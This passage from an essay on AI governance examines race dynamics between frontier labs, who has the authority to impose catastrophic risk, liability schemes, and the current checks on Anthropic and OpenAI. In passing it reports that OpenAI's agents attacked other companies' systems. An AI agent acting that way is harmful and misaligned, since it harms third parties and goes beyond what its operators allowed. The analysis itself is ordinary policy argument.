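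These numbers, again invented, illustrate his main result. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, the leader loses 10 by deploying the AI, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe whoever deploys it. The leader can expect 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. The follower can expect −200, because it shares the catastrophe and gets no prize. Both expect to lose, but leading is better by 70. If each player instead loses 2,000 in a catastrophe, the leader expects −330 and the follower −400, so the difference is still 70. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision because both players suffer equally.

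Now suppose each player believes that its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, each thinks leading is better by 170, and this rises to 270 if the loss would be 2,000. Tan calls the extra amount the "saviour premium". The players who fear a catastrophe most therefore have the strongest reason to rush.

The saviour premium depends on the same difference in safety as *w* − *c*. If one player is 10 points safer, its victory reduces the danger, unless rushing destroys that advantage. But each player can believe it is the safer one, though at most one of them can be right.

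Tan's result also depends on assuming that if one player waits, its rival will deploy, which is like setting *q* at 1. He acknowledges this, describing the rival's acceleration as the default once a race has begun. Other models that let the rival respond give different results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, and safety research gradually makes more advanced AI safe. The greater the danger, the more likely the firms are to slow down. At intermediate levels of danger, they may settle into either racing or pacing.

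The outcome also depends on who bears the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzes a game in which an unsafe player risks only its own winnings. Players in this game still accept a great deal of risk. If both must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, then below a maximum risk of about 51 percent, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe. Between 51 and 92 percent, it is also stable for both to be safe. Above 92 percent, only safety is stable.

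Researchers also disagree about whether labs should know how advanced their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues find that such knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports newer work in which hidden capabilities make it harder for labs to keep to a slower pace. Both could be true. Knowing that a rival is close encourages a lab to rush, but a lab that has agreed to slow down needs to know that its rival is doing the same.

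Tan proposes that a lab should deposit a large sum before deploying and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The lab would pay in advance because nobody could collect after an extinction. To completely remove the incentive to rush, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each player would suffer in the catastrophe. No company could afford that, but a smaller deposit would still help. He also suggests sharing the prize, because a lab that will receive part of it anyway has less reason to rush.

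He is less convincing when he predicts that the warning from a limited disaster won't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. An attack by OpenAI's agents did little damage, yet it helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing.

### The figures the labs would have to give

Askell and colleagues give no calculation for Anthropic's "calculated bet", and the estimates from Hubinger and Amodei cover AI as a whole, so they don't provide *w* or *c*. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", which means that *a* is greater than zero, but he doesn't say by how much. Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Musk as examples of benevolent preemption, but in the statements he cites, they give reasons and no probabilities.

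A lab could publish a range for each of the five numbers, with its reasons, and say which values would make it stop. The ranges would be partly guesses, but the lab is already acting on those guesses. Publishing them would let outsiders check whether the lab had counted other careful labs, allowed for its own bias, and kept extinction separate from lesser disasters.

A lab that is no safer than the worse actor does not meet the proportionality condition. Whether a safer lab meets it is undetermined, because the answer can change if certain numbers shift by a few points, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not supplied those numbers in making their case.

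## Who may decide, and who answers for it

A lab that had correctly calculated that building a dangerous capability would lower the total risk would still have to show that it was entitled to decide for everyone, because being right about what should happen doesn't give anyone the authority to impose it. A retired judge may know better than the jury that a defendant is guilty, but she still may not imprison him herself.

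*Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, by Buchanan and Keohane, calls an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, so that people have a reason to follow its decisions even when they disagree with one. The paper distinguishes legitimacy from legality and popularity. People may believe an institution is legitimate only because it has hidden damaging facts about itself. Training a frontier model is legal and the products are popular, but neither fact gives a lab the right to decide for everyone.

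Buchanan and Keohane ask whether an institution respects basic human rights, does roughly what it says it does, and provides benefits that people couldn't get without it. It must also be open enough for others to judge it, and it must be clear who they are and what standards they apply. An institution can pass these tests without being perfectly just. Buchanan and Keohane wrote the tests for bodies like the United Nations Security Council, but they also suit a company that says it acts for humanity.

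### Whether the people at risk must have a say

Customers who distrust Anthropic can cancel their subscriptions, but avoiding Claude wouldn't protect a schoolteacher in Lagos from a catastrophe. Her position makes it easiest to understand Carlsmith's view that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

A reasonable way to give the people at risk a say is to require that they have representatives who see the evidence, can refuse a plan, and can lose their positions if they decide badly. Approval from Washington alone wouldn't meet this standard, because the teacher can't vote in American elections. Requiring everyone's consent would be less reasonable, since one person could then block any plan.

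A lab might argue that the people affected by its decision would agree if they understood the choice. Doctors reason this way when an unconscious patient will die without surgery, but they are not allowed to when the patient is awake and they would rather not ask.

The labs' better reply is that waiting for permission could leave AI to the worse actor. Authorities sometimes fail to act, as when the Security Council did very little to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. Buchanan and Keohane conclude that although the council is legitimate, it isn't the only body that may authorize force. Likewise, a lab doesn't have to wait forever for governments that refuse to decide.

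But Buchanan and Keohane think unilateral action is dangerous enough to justify strict limits on the alternatives. They most favor what they call precommitment regimes, in which a country chooses in advance who may intervene on its territory and in what circumstances, such as a coup against its elected government. Nobody then has to seek permission during the crisis. A legislature could similarly decide in advance to authorize AI models that find software flaws, under fixed safeguards, and to require a separate decision for any AI system that its makers might be unable to control.

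An emergency excuses acting without permission only while there is no time to ask, and OpenAI has had eleven years to ask. The labs have asked for some oversight in that time, including the regulator Amodei wants. But in 2024, California considered a bill that would have let the state take a developer to court before its model had harmed anyone. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic asked legislators to narrow that power sharply. Anthropic later judged that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm, but the governor vetoed it.

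### Evidence before, review afterwards

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), written around the time of the Iraq war, Buchanan and Keohane had already tried to design a way to authorize dangerous acts. They argue that preventive war could be justified, but only under rules that make governments answer for what they claim.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, a government that wanted to attack would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council before acting and agree to let an impartial body investigate afterwards. If the investigators found that its claims had been inaccurate or its force disproportionate, it would face sanctions. A powerful state might refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it hand over assets to a third party in advance. The United States and Iran used a similar arrangement to settle the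 hostage crisis in 1981.

States that opposed the attack would also have to answer for their claims. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, explains that if the investigators found the attack justified, states that had stayed out of it might have to help pay for reconstruction. If the Security Council blocked the attack, the government proposing it could take its case to a coalition of democracies, though Buchanan and Keohane later became skeptical of that option.

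A frontier lab could follow a similar procedure:

1. Before training a dangerous model, the lab gives an impartial body a written case. It names the worse actor, says how close that actor is, lists the safer courses it rejected, and gives a range for each of the five numbers in the proportionality model.
2. The body checks the evidence, including any secret intelligence, and can refuse, delay or set conditions. Its members own no stake in any lab, and some come from countries that have no frontier labs.
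3. The lab deposits a large sum and agrees to a later review.
4. On a fixed date, reviewers compare the lab's case with what happened. They check how close the rival really was, whether the lab kept its safeguards in place, and what harm the model did.
5. If the lab's case was false or careless, it loses the deposit and must wait before training its next model. If the body refused without good reason, its members have to explain themselves publicly and can lose their seats.

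The reviewers could often find out how far the rival had got, even though they could never know for certain what it would have done if the lab had held back. In the Cold War, spy planes and satellites eventually settled the arguments about how many bombers and missiles the Soviets had.

Banta collects the main objections to the original proposal. Luban points out that the institutions don't exist and may not for a long time. Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, doubts that any such body could bind powerful states unless it were close to a world government. Buchanan answers that powerful states would submit because they need credibility and allies. That seems optimistic about a superpower, but it is more plausible for labs, which governments can already fine. A lab also returns with a new model every few months, so if it exaggerated a threat, the reviewers could soon hold that against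 it.

Banta's own objection is that the proposal neglects what happens after the war. He concludes that if the United States had followed these rules in Iraq in 2003, they would not have reduced the harm of the aftermath enough. A review of a lab would have the same weakness if it ended when the model came out, because somebody still has to protect the model from thieves and withdraw it if it proves more dangerous than the lab expected.

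For a risk of human extinction, which would leave nobody to impose a penalty, the decision beforehand matters far more than the review.

### Paying for the damage

Walzer thought leaders who do wrong for good reasons should accept a penalty that fits the crime. In a democracy, the public may share some of the guilt. The philosopher David Archard argues that citizens who authorize politicians to act for them can get dirty hands too. One can object that voters seldom know about secret wrongs and that many voted for someone else.

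Hardly anyone outside the labs has authorized them to do anything, so the public shares much less of the guilt. Even the investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November have almost no control over the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. But these investors stand to profit, which is a reason for them to bear some of the cost of any damage.

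Under American law, someone who damages another person's property out of necessity can still have to pay for it. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out, while the waves threw it against the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the crew had acted prudently, but that the ship's owner still had to pay $500 for the damage because the crew had saved the ship by deliberately keeping it where it damaged the dock.

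A lab that endangered people to prevent something worse could be in the same position, justified in what it did but still liable for the damage. Its lawyers might instead cite *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). San Francisco's chief magistrate had blown up a house to stop a fire from spreading, and California's Supreme Court held that he didn't have to pay for it, because he had acted to save the city and not his own property. Labs also say they are protecting the public. But the magistrate held public office and wasn't selling anything, so a company that earns billions from the same act looks much more like the shipowner.

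Ordinary compensation is too small for AI accidents, because it covers only the damage done, and a minor accident may have risked far worse. OpenAI's agents did little damage when they attacked other companies' systems, so OpenAI would owe little. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. Suppose an accident costs $10 million but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $1 trillion. The lab would pay the $10 million plus $100 million for the risk. Weil also wants compulsory insurance and strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful.

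The European Union is moving partway toward this. Its new product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. Someone injured by an AI system will not have to prove that its maker was negligent, but will usually have to prove that the system was defective.

Anthropic has told investors that insurance may not be available for the largest risks. The company has put 846.8 million shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $70 billion at November's offer price, enough to pay for a great deal of damage. But the fund would work like Buchanan and Keohane's deposit only if people harmed by Anthropic's models had a legal claim on it.

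### Who can stop a lab now

The table compares the existing checks on frontier labs.

| Check | Who can stop the lab | On what evidence | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The directors, four of seven of whom the trust elects | What managers tell the directors and trustees | Shareholders and staff |
| OpenAI's foundation | Its safety committee, which can halt a release | The company's tests and briefings | Investors, including the foundation |
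| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, though they can report what they find | Access like an employee's | Anthropic's reputation |
| Published risk reports | Nobody | What the lab discloses | The lab's reputation |
| California law | Nobody directly, though the state can seek fines | Published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers | The lab, through small fines |
| EU law | The European Commission, within Europe | The lab's documents and the Commission's own tests | The lab and its European customers |
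| US access scheme | The federal government, in practice | Testing before release | The lab and its customers |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | A court in San Francisco | Executives' warnings and any evidence the court admits | The companies and their users if it succeeds, the nonprofits if it fails |

Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that being a public benefit corporation doesn't make its directors directly accountable to the people its work affects. It created the trust partly to address this, and trustees with no financial stake choose directors.

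The trust kept its four board seats after the company went public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, which lets them elect the other three directors. The trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but it can do so only through the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

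Even the trust's majority is less secure than it looks. The trust chooses four directors, but one of those seats has different rules, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). When the trust appoints someone to that seat, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees decide. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. If the trust tried to remove this director for siding with the founders and the employees objected, the director and the founders' three could outvote the trust's other three. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

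The structure does protect the company from investors who want it to move faster. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their shares carry no general vote. Contracts may put more pressure on the company than shareholders can. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. These commitments would make a long pause very expensive, regardless of who elects the directors.

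A board may have the legal power to stop a company and still be unable to use it, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid". Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. They may have handled the firing badly, but any director thinking of stopping a lab now knows that they could lose their seat for trying.

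OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own tests. That is a stronger formal power than Anthropic's trustees have. But the foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members, and the foundation owned about a quarter of the company, so it too would lose money by halting a release.

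The evaluators Amodei has invited into Anthropic would see far more than any outside critic. He wants them to examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. They would check and report, but he gives them no power to stop anything. Their reports would still make it harder for Anthropic to break a promise quietly.

Published risk reports let a wider public check a lab's reasoning. The nonprofit METR reviewed one of Anthropic's, and according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had a version with five passages that the public couldn't read, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The scrutiny was real, but Anthropic decided what to hand over. Buchanan and Keohane criticize a similar weakness in the UN Charter, under which a state that uses force in self-defense reports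 on its own conduct and faces no penalty if its report is poor.

Laws can impose penalties, but so far these are small. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of its 2025 law. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, based on Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for its third-quarter revenue. The European Union can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the European market, but withdrawal would not prevent the model from escaping from a data center outside Europe.

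The American government has shown that it can act faster. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that gives officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis called this a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public therefore can't tell what evidence would lead officials to stop a model, or whether they would stop one that was dangerous but useful to the government.

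On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal reports that they cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A court would give both sides a public hearing, which none of the other checks does. But an American order wouldn't bind a Chinese lab, and executives may stop giving candid warnings if those warnings help the plaintiffs win.

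### When the people judging the danger profit from it

Anthropic's seven founders have large sums at stake when deciding whether building dangerous capabilities is necessary. At the offer price of $83, each founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth almost $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

A judgment is weaker evidence when the person making it has a financial interest in the answer, even if the judgment is correct. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that building a certain model is necessary. An impartial reviewer would call it necessary 90 percent of the time when it is, and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. If she says it is necessary, your estimate should rise to about 82 percent. A lab with a financial interest in the model might call it necessary 95 percent of the time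 when it is, and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. If the lab says it is necessary, your estimate should rise only to about 54 percent. The lab can be this biased without anyone there lying, if its staff find reasons to go ahead more convincing than reasons to stop.

With the same numbers, if the lab said building was *not* necessary, your estimate should fall to 20 percent. A company's statements deserve more weight when they go against its own interest, so Amodei's call to slow down is more informative than his claim that others would build anyway. But a slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect the companies already in the lead.

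He warned in September that AI's growing ability to build better AI must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". The next month, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic told investors that pursuing this was its core business plan and that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. The company may believe both, but its directors would then have to decide whether the danger was great enough to give up a plan that, on this reading, its business depends on.

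Defenders can reply that Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and that people with no connection to a lab often don't know enough to judge it. Outside reviewers have interests too. Evaluators need the labs to keep giving them access, and governments want their own country to get the capabilities first. These are good reasons to have several reviewers with different interests, and to let none of them depend on the lab for money or access.

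### The dangers of government control

Giving the decision to a government would take it away from the founders, but the government might abuse that power. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and letting AI alone decide to kill people. When the company refused to drop these limits early this year, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, labeled it a "supply chain risk". Wiblin notes that the government had previously used this label only for foreign adversaries, and that the label threatened the company's other business. A federal court ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

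Critics thought Anthropic had made a decision that belonged to elected leaders. Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), a retired Army officer objects that rules for war had come to depend on a single company's board and its founder's conscience. He would replace private contracts with binding standards from an independent panel drawn from industry, the military, government and civil society.

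Wiblin, who supports more public oversight of AI, answers that supporting oversight doesn't mean accepting whatever a government demands. You can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object if he uses it to collect bribes. The Pentagon could also have ended the contract and found another supplier. He thinks a democracy must leave people free to refuse work they oppose.

I think Wiblin is right about this case, but his argument doesn't help a lab that wants to build dangerous capabilities. A company needs much less authority to refuse to do something than to put other people's lives at risk.

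The Pentagon dispute supports limiting a government's power over labs more than it supports leaving the decision to the labs. A law could state what evidence justifies stopping a model, set a deadline for the decision, and let the company appeal to a court. That would make it harder for officials to use safety as a pretext for punishing a lab that refused to help with surveillance. The law still wouldn't give the teacher in Lagos a say. That would require an international body, or at least an agreement that included her government.

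Anthropic and OpenAI do not meet the authority condition. Nobody who represents the people at risk has approved the companies' decision to build, and most of the insiders who could stop them stand to lose money or their positions by doing so. Anthropic lets outsiders examine its work more than the law requires, but those outsiders can't stop the company. Neither company can create an international authority by itself, but each could agree now to an independent review of its claims about rivals and deposit money to back those claims.
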